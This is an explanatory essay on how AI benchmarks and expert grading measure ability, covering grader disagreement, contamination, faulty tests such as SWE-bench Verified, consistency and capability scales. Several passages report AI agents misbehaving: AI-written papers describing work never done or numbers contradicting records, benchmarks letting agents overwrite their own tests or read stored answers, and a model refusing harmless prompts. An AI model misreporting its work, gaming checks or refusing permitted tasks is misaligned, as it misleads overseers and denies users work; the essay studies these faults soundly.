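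Another result from 2026 shows that expert opinion can be a poor answer key. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ operations by the method taught in school. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For matrices with a million rows, n^(9/4) is about 32 times as large as n².

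An exam written in 2025 couldn't have tested this question properly because nobody knew the answer. A careful author would have left it out. Otherwise the answer key might have contained the popular guess of 2, and a response of 9/4 would have been marked wrong.

The two halves of the result also need different kinds of checking. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again for themselves. People could also have tested such a method by comparing its output on examples with that of older methods. The November paper adds that no method can do better. Testing could not have shown this, because people can only test methods that somebody has already thought of.

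Even when software checks a proof, people must confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, since an error in a definition could turn a famous problem into an easy one. The software also can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

Formal proofs are rarely possible outside mathematics and some areas of computing. To prove that a mare should have surgery, a vet would first have to decide exactly how to weigh pain, money and risk against each other, which is much of what the owner wants advice about.

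### How often experts agree

Most professional work has to be graded by expert judgement, and experts often disagree. In PRBench, a benchmark of open-ended questions in finance and law, finance experts agreed about 80% of the time when they graded the same answers. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed 71% of the time on which piece of work was better.

To see what 80% agreement does to a score, assume that every answer really is either acceptable or unacceptable, and that each grader independently reaches the right verdict with probability p. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

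agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 80% then means p is about 0.89. With one grader per answer, a flawless system would score about 89%, and its developer couldn't tell from the score whether the missing 11 points came from the system's errors or the graders'. Disagreement between graders also makes systems look more alike. If two systems gave acceptable answers 90% and 70% of the time, they would score about 81% and 65%, so a difference of 20 points would shrink to about 15.

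Taking the majority verdict of three graders would raise the flawless system's score to about 96%. But this works only if the graders make independent mistakes and there is a right verdict. If half of a profession favours caution and half favours early treatment, a larger panel will measure the split more precisely but won't show which half is right.

Simple percentages can also make experts look more consistent than they are. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on only about a quarter of the decisions, yet about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

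These two figures are compatible because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, then each has accepted 125 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its choices. Two committees that each chose 250 papers at random would disagree on about 375, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that an AI system can do expert-level research, especially if its developer doesn't report the failures. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one in. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, avoided this problem by reporting that one of the three AI-written papers it submitted to a workshop in 2025 had passed review.

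Kirgis and colleagues tried to get better judgements by asking the people who knew each question best. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but weren't yet public. One was about precisely controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other about detecting failures in a type of neural network. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

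Both authors clearly rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they chose their data and experiments badly, and their conclusions didn't follow from their evidence. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent.

This kind of grading also has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Grading also takes days of specialists' time, so the study covers only two papers.

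### AI models as graders

Using language models as graders would make open-ended tests much cheaper. How well this works depends on how much judgement the grading requires. To grade HLE, the language model o3-mini mostly had to recognise when two forms of an answer, such as a fraction and a decimal, were equivalent. Grading APEX-Agents was harder, but Mercor's AI judge had precise written criteria and made few mistakes.

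Overall quality is harder to judge. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. This small gap doesn't show that the grader is nearly as good as an expert, because a single model may have the same bias every time, perhaps towards longer reports. More comparisons won't remove that bias, whereas experts' disagreements partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons if they have unrelated causes.

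METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models on judgement and reported the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, also asks models to score arguments and compares their scores with those of experts. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) extends the trend since 2023 and predicts that models will match human experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028. Because the experts' scores serve as the answer key, the test could show that a model had matched the experts but not that it had surpassed them.

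AI graders may already be useful for finding faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human authors later noticed. The reviews never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents made poor use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats to their findings instead of changing direction.

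A grader who sees only the finished paper can miss more serious problems. Welleck found that 114 of the 135 AI-written papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the AI reviewer it tested "cannot be trusted in isolation", and adds a review that considers the underlying research files. Human reviewers would also need those files to catch such problems.

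### A "growing chasm"

Several AI researchers think checkable tests now give a misleading picture of progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are concerned that forecasts of AI soon automating AI research rely mostly on tests where success is easy to verify.

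The way companies train models is one reason to expect such a gap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a program can check the result at once, as in coding and mathematics, and much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. A benchmark made only of checkable tasks will therefore tend to test models on what they have practised most, so it may exaggerate how good they are at the rest of an expert's work.

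Kapoor and colleagues cite the two rejected papers as evidence. METR's results also fit their view. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In Surge AI's tax benchmark, where agents must sort through conflicting records and raise issues that clients haven't asked about, the best model passed 10.8% of the time. But a pass requires meeting at least 95% of the criteria, and there is no score for human tax advisers.

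This is good evidence of a gap, but little evidence of whether the gap is growing. Measuring a trend would take similar open-ended tests from at least two dates, and such tests are hard to compare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) found that most of those published so far lack at least one basic element, such as a clear definition of what they measure or a record of human help. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their own open-ended testing regularly, which should help.

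According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, some outside experts have objected that the agents in the study lacked guardrails and that software with tighter controls would have prevented some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all of the same failures appeared. The objection might still hold for software that nobody has tried.

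### Whether open-ended work is catching up

Todd accepts that AI is worse at tasks that are hard to verify but argues that it is improving at them quickly and is only a couple of years behind. For example, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the realistic legal tasks in the Harvey LAB benchmark in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, and that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less verifiable tasks but take longer.

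Some of Todd's evidence is weaker. Books that are more than a quarter AI-generated now earn about 10% of book revenue, and readers in a New York Times quiz preferred AI text to text by famous authors more than half the time. These figures show that people buy and enjoy AI writing, but don't show that it meets an expert standard. TasteVal, which Todd uses as evidence of research taste, scores models on measured results, so it is itself a checkable task.

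The two sides may disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. If a model's score rose from 50% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 20% on open-ended ones, the gap would have grown from 45 to 70 points even though the open-ended score had quadrupled. Open-ended performance could also have stayed two years behind checkable performance throughout. Kapoor and colleagues would then be right that the gap had grown, even if it might soon close, as Todd argues.

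A task can be both open-ended and verifiable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models have never seen. The task is open-ended, but the result is a measured gain in performance, so graders have little to disagree about. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

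Vague marking doesn't explain the agents' failure there. AI systems have solved some famous open problems in mathematics, which are open-ended too, possibly because an agent can check its reasoning cheaply as it works on a proof, while each new idea in machine learning needs a slow and expensive experiment. If so, forecasts for other professions should depend on how quickly an AI system can detect its mistakes, as well as on whether an examiner can mark the final answer.

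Another way to test the claim is to look at companies' own records. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks the system can complete at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are very rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capabilities and the companies' tasks differed from METR's. But even if the ratios were ten times too high, the benchmark estimates would still be more than three times as long as the companies' figures.

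## What a right or wrong answer shows about ability

Even when the key is correct and a computer can check every answer, a mark shows only whether the answer was right. People usually want to know whether the system has the ability behind it. How much a right answer tells them depends on how often a system without the ability would also give it:

strength of evidence = P(right | ability) / P(right | no ability)

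On a short-answer question about the dose of a sedative for a horse, a system that understands dosing might be right 95% of the time, and one that doesn't might be right 5% of the time. The first kind of system is then 19 times as likely to answer correctly. If we thought beforehand that a system was equally likely to be either kind, a right answer should make us 95% sure that it understands dosing.

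But if the training text included the question and its answer, the second kind of system might answer correctly 80% of the time. The ratio would then fall to about 1.2, and we should be only 54% sure.

A wrong answer can lose its value as evidence in a similar way. With reliable marking, it would be 19 times as likely to come from a system that doesn't understand dosing as from one that does. If the marking software rejects half of all correct answers, it is less than twice as likely.

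### Right answers without the ability

The best-known way for a system to score without the intended ability is contamination, where test questions appear in its training data. A system can also guess, exploit a weakness in the marking, or find the answer during the test. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that are easy to look up to prevent the last of these.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such faults in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. They set two conditions. "Task validity" means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. "Outcome validity" means that the marking passes an agent if and only if it solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity. The table gives four examples.

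| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some requests are impossible, and an agent passes these by changing nothing | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics chips | The checker varies the numbers it feeds in, but not their arrangement | Correctness is about 31 percentage points too high |
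| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 percentage points too low |

An agent that does nothing scored higher on τ-bench's airline tasks than one built on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of them. In some tasks, such as when a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent can pass these tasks without reading the request.

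KernelBench checks a program by running it on random inputs and comparing the output with that of a correct program. This catches a mistake only if the inputs expose it. The common operation ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a checker that tried only negative numbers would accept a program that always returned zero. KernelBench also left correct answers in the chip's memory, where a program could read them.

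The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what a useless agent could score, which may be far from how much real agents' scores were inflated. The KernelBench figure is better evidence of inflation, because Zhu and colleagues got it by rechecking programs that an AI system had written. Other researchers have since tightened KernelBench's checks, but *Measuring the Checker* (2026) points out that none of these repairs came with a measurement of how well the checker worked.

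### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each task gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before programmers fixed the bug. The model must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

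OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI questioned whether the remaining failures were the models' fault (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers checked each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

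In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, for instance, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out.

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, just above the best model's 80.9%. The real limit is probably a little different, since OpenAI describes some of these tasks as extremely difficult rather than impossible, and it didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

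GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. To pass the tests for one of them, a solution needed a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included statements that the project had added this setting in about version 4.1 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model was apparently drawing on published notes about later versions of the program. The 31 tasks are worth 6 points on the benchmark, equal to the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

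A programmer who knows the project well might also remember "edit_only", and nobody at work would object. But a pass on that task is poor evidence that a model can repair unfamiliar code from a fault report, which is what most readers would take the score to mean.

OpenAI then tested for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models tested, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes almost word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

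This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but much weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI gives examples of contamination but doesn't say how many tasks were affected. A model can also remember a fix it could have written anyway.

The tests could also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Small differences between leading models' scores therefore mean very little, although models that scored 80% were surely better at programming than those that scored 20%.

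OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same search found contamination in that benchmark too, but it was rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Private, fresh and altered questions

Most testers can't search a model's training data, so they usually look for signs of contamination in its scores. One method, used by Humanity's Last Exam, is to keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on the public questions.

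Private questions may not stay private, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers means sending the questions there, and the developer could keep them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind to build trust in such tests by running them in cryptographically secure environments. Even perfect secrecy wouldn't help if the questions came from a public textbook.

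The mathematicians in Leipzig avoided this problem by writing fresh questions after the model's training had ended. A lower score on fresh questions could mean that the model had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Testing people on both sets helps to separate these explanations.

Suppose an AI system's score falls from 90% on the old horse exam to 70% on the new one, while the average for a group of vets falls from 72% to 66%. The new exam seems to be about 6 points harder, which leaves 14 points of the system's fall unexplained. This assumes that the added difficulty is the same for the system as for the vets. The comparison also wouldn't reveal whether the system had practised thousands of very similar questions, since that would help it on both exams.

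The third method is to change a detail of a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In Humanity's First Exam, a test of simple questions by Kelly and colleagues, about 8% of the wrong answers came from models solving the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accepting a false premise. Altered questions are better at detecting memorised answers than memorised methods. A system that has memorised how to solve one type of dosing problem, such as calculating a horse's dose from its weight, will still get the right answer when the examiner changes the weight.

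Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, took this idea further by inventing languages with rules that rarely or never occur together in real languages. They described the rules in English and gave no example sentences. The patterns of ordinary text would often lead a model away from the correct answer, so a right answer would be hard to explain as imitation.

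The models changed their output in the direction that the rules required, and some of their translations matched the answer key exactly. Results varied a lot between models, which included GPT-4o and several others with downloadable weights. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models understand language as people do. But the experiment is good evidence that models can do more than repeat common patterns of words. It also shows that a right answer can reveal a lot about ability when the question's author has ruled out the easy ways to get it.

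### Sixteen right answers in a row

A right answer shows only that a system succeeded once, even if memorization and lucky marking played no part. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, tests whether models can consistently answer easy questions correctly. Each of its 136 question families has an original prompt and three close variants, such as the same puzzle with the people renamed or the same picture with the objects rearranged.

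The top five of the 18 models were wrong on only about 3% of single attempts, yet they averaged 85.8% on whole families. This family measure is stricter than one right answer to each of the four prompts. Each model attempted every prompt six times, and the score for a family is:

family score = ∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

- cⱼ is the number of right answers in six attempts at prompt j.
- C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n.
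- ∏ⱼ means that we multiply the results for the four prompts together.

A family's score is the probability that 16 answers, four drawn at random from the six attempts at each of its four prompts, are all right. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, the probability of drawing four right answers for that prompt is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or 5/15, and the family's score drops from 100% to 33%.

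How far a 3% error rate should pull down the family score depends on where the errors fall.

| Pattern of errors | Expected family score |
|---|---|
| Each answer has an independent 3% chance of being wrong | 0.97¹⁶, or 61% |
| The model always fails the same 3% of prompts, scattered at random among the families | 0.97⁴, or 88.5% |
| The model always fails every prompt in the same 3% of families | 97% |

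The top five models' average of 85.8% is close to the second pattern. A model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again, so most of these errors are not random slips. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. Counting a prompt as solved if any of four attempts was right raises this only to 97.9%, so asking again almost never helped.

A family score near 97% would have suggested that models failed whole families of prompts because they lacked particular abilities, such as counting objects. To check this, Kelly and colleagues calculated what each model would score if its failures on prompts in the same family were independent. They took the share of prompts on which all four attempts were correct and raised it to the fourth power.

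| Model | Single attempts | Four attempts at one prompt all right | Family score expected if prompts were unrelated | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

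The actual scores are only 2 or 3 points higher, so failing one prompt is little help in predicting whether a model will fail the other three. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, but only 11 on the other three prompts combined. Most of these models could evidently do that kind of reasoning, but something about one prompt led them to answer wrongly.

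Examiners usually treat the answer to one question as evidence of how someone would answer similar ones. This is risky with AI models, even when the questions look almost identical, and no one yet seems able to predict which variants a model will get wrong.

However, the prompts are not typical easy questions, because the researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They filtered the variants in a similar way. The 18 models therefore probably do better than 97% on ordinary easy questions, although most of them came out too late to be used in the filtering.

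### How consistent an expert has to be

Human experts make mistakes too, so a fair standard for AI can't be perfection. Kelly and colleagues tested four people, who answered each original prompt once, without calculators or other help, and got 90.8% right. Unlike the models, they didn't repeat prompts or try variants.

That 90.8% is lower than the single-attempt score of each of the top five models. It is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people solved its original prompt. Before this filtering, people got 80.3% right.

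We can only guess how people would have done on the family measure. If their 9.2% error rate came from independent slips, they would get all 16 answers right in about 21% of families. If each error came from a prompt that a person would always fail, they would do so in about 68%. Both figures are below 85.8%, so we have no reason from this exam to think that ordinary people are more consistent than the best models on these questions.

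Different questions were hard for people and models. Across the full set of original prompts, people did best on those that involved looking at pictures (84%) and worst on mathematics and following procedures (76%). The models did worst on pictures and best on mathematics. This is a failure of measurement invariance, so a person and a model with the same total score would have different weaknesses.

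How consistent people expect an expert to be depends on the job. A mathematician who finds one proof in twenty attempts has done well, because she can throw away the other nineteen. A vet who gives ten injections a day and gets 3% of the doses wrong would make about six mistakes in 20 working days. Clinics deal with this by having people check each other's work. A second look by the same vet will catch many random slips, but when a model makes the same mistake every time, only a different checker is likely to notice.

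*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows how much a model's results on longer tasks can vary between attempts. Several models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks solved every time, at 47.53%.

GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, but second on solving tasks in all 20 attempts, with 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, it would almost never have solved one 20 times in a row, so it must have been nearly certain to solve some tasks and likely to fail others. An employer who knew which tasks it solved reliably could safely leave those to Astra. Kimi-K3 would be more useful to someone who could recognise a good result among 20 attempts.

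Most comparisons with professionals can't show whether the model or the professional is more consistent. GDPval, for example, compares a model's work with one deliverable from one expert, so it doesn't show whether the expert would do as well the next day.

### Why a failure may not mean an inability

A low score is often weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, because the people testing it may not have brought the ability out. Researchers call this under-elicitation. The causes include poor instructions, missing tools and too little computing time.

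Humanity's First Exam shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how much it reasons before answering. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a family score of 8.0% at its minimal setting, where it did almost no reasoning, and 44.7% at its high setting. The low setting, which allows a small amount of reasoning, was enough for 78% of that gain. Someone who had tested only the minimal setting would have badly underestimated the model.

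Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and procedural questions rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but its score on questions about pictures rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. More thinking removed few of the failures on pictures, so they are better evidence of a real weakness than the low-effort failures on mathematical and procedural questions. They aren't conclusive, because the models had no tools, and a model that could run code to enlarge part of a picture might have done better.

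The software around a model can also change the result. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compares six models on 17 tasks, with each model writing code in a single pass or working inside one of two agent programs. Most of the gains from the agent programs came on tasks that a model had already solved some of the time, and some models became less reliable on particular tasks. Which program was better depended on the model, so a test that uses only one may rank two models in the opposite order from a test that uses another. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

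Models sometimes fail a question by refusing to answer it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts on Humanity's First Exam, apparently because of safety filters. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the prompts are harmless. That is reasonable for measuring how useful the model is, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model can count coffee mugs.

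Marking software can also fail correct work. OSWorld's checker looks for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. That looks like the most an agent could lose, since the agent would have had to complete all 13 broken tasks, which are 28% of the 46, to lose that much. The figure applies only to OSWorld's Chrome tasks.

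Checking only the questions and answers would not have revealed this fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) explains that a mark in this kind of test depends on how the instructions, reference solution, marking code and computer environment work together. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task automatically, to show that the task is still possible. They also recommend investigating odd results, such as an agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones.

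A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if testers have shown that the task is possible and have tried better instructions, more time and suitable tools. Repeating the test is not enough, because the task itself may be faulty. OpenAI had o3 attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified 64 times, which would normally rule out bad luck, but most of the tasks it couldn't solve consistently turned out to be faulty.

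## Whether scores support claims of human-level or superhuman intelligence

Claims that AI has reached human-level intelligence usually rest on many benchmarks, because no single test covers enough abilities. Anyone making such a claim needs to combine the results and place people on the same scale, both of which are difficult.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A simple average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because different systems have taken different tests. A model that gets 80% on an easy test may be much weaker than one that gets 30% on a hard test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

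score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α, the slope, is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose the veterinary college has an easy exam and a hard exam, both with a slope of 2, and sets the easy exam's difficulty at 0. Of the three AI systems tested, only Birch takes both exams.

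| System | Easy exam | Hard exam | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 73% | not taken | 0.5 |
| Birch | 88% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Cedar | not taken | 88% | 2.0 |

Birch scores 88% on the easy exam, so its capability is 1.0, since σ(2 × 1.0) is 88%. It scores 50% on the hard exam, so that exam's difficulty must also be 1.0. Cedar's 88% on the hard exam then puts its capability at 2.0. We can compare Aspen with Cedar, although they never took the same exam, and predict that Aspen would get about 27% on the hard exam and Cedar 98% on the easy one.

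Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, finding the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. The fitted values were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year.

These numbers have no natural unit or zero. The researchers set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing the slopes by ten would leave the predicted scores unchanged. So although 2.65 is 66% more than 1.60, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more intelligent than GPT-4. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though no model had answered any new questions.

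### Where people fall on the scale

A capability of 2.65 would be easier to interpret if we knew where people fall on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to estimate this by entering groups of people into the calculation as if they were AI models, using human scores from earlier studies.

| Group | Capability | Human scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers on MMLU (34.5%) and ScienceQA (88.4%) |
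| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Educated non-specialists on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (21.9%) |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Two groups on GPQA Diamond (81.2% and 69.7%) and an estimate for MMLU (89.8%) |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams on FrontierMath (35%) and finance experts on PRBench (79.6%) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | One player on GeoBench (90%) and one mathematician on MATH (90%) |

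On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model included, scored 2.81. The Lab concluded that models had passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The Lab limits this conclusion to technical and scientific benchmarks and says it doesn't mean models can replace experts at work.

The human estimates are much less precise than two decimal places suggest. Most groups' estimates rest on two to four scores, which researchers gathered in very different ways. The domain experts' estimate relies on only two benchmarks, and their MMLU score is partly a guess. The committee's 79.6% on PRBench measures how often finance experts agreed with one another, not how well they would do on the test.

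The top performers' estimated capability of 4.53 is especially uncertain because the curve flattens near 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, raising a score from 90% to 95% raises the estimated capability by 0.37. AI would need about eight months to gain that much at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. A few more right answers from one mathematician could therefore noticeably move the date when AI seems to overtake the best humans.

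The Lab forecasts that date as October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028. The range doesn't include the uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the scale. In mathematics, the forecast already looks too late. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, and an AI-generated proof settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Both are much harder than matching a medallist's 90% on competition problems. But the forecast is for a combined scale, and success in mathematics doesn't show that AI has passed the best people at everything else on it.

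### When average people come out above experts

Before making these estimates, the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC-AGI and WinoGrande, because they are easy for people but have been hard for AI. When it put them back, average humans ranked above the domain experts.

Part of the reason is missing data. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which counted as difficult because AI models had struggled with them. Experts had mostly taken hard science exams and had no recorded scores on the common-sense tests. When the Lab assumed that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average.

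The other problem would remain even with complete data. Suppose a stable hand counts the mugs in a picture correctly 99% of the time and an AI system does so 70% of the time, but the system gets 90% on a veterinary exam and the stable hand gets 35%. In the formula, a test-taker with a higher capability scores higher on every benchmark. The stable hand's capability would therefore have to be higher than the system's to fit the mug scores, but lower to fit the exam scores. No pair of capability values fits both, so the result is a compromise that depends on how many tests of each kind the researchers include.

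AI models also differ from one another in this way, though less dramatically. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models beat their predicted scores on GeoBench. A single number still predicted most scores fairly well, which makes it useful for comparing AI models with each other, though much less useful for comparing them with people.

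Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable if the aim is to compare technical skills. But the result would not support a claim of human-level intelligence, because the comparison leaves out some things that people do better.

### What a common factor among models shows

Another argument for general intelligence in AI starts from the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, contributed to performance on every test. Researchers have since looked for a similar pattern in AI using factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in many scores could come from a few hidden quantities, called factors.

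Factor analyses of benchmark scores usually find one dominant factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, were "economic" ones meant to represent paid work. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

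The models' release dates also explained about half of the variation in the first factor. A similar pattern would appear if we tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling, arithmetic and sprinting. Older children would do better at all three, so the scores would rise together even if spelling and sprinting had nothing else in common.

This can produce quite large correlations. If release date explained half of the variation in each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connected them, their scores would still have a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, so something besides release date probably connects the scores. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true fall could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 points.

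Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks measured something distinct. They didn't form a separate factor under the rule set before the analysis. But when Zhu predicted a model's score on each economic benchmark from the model's other 11 scores, three factors worked slightly better than a simple average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. Three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks better. So a single number captures most of the differences between models, and the little it misses isn't specific to paid work. The small advantage of three factors reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well overall.

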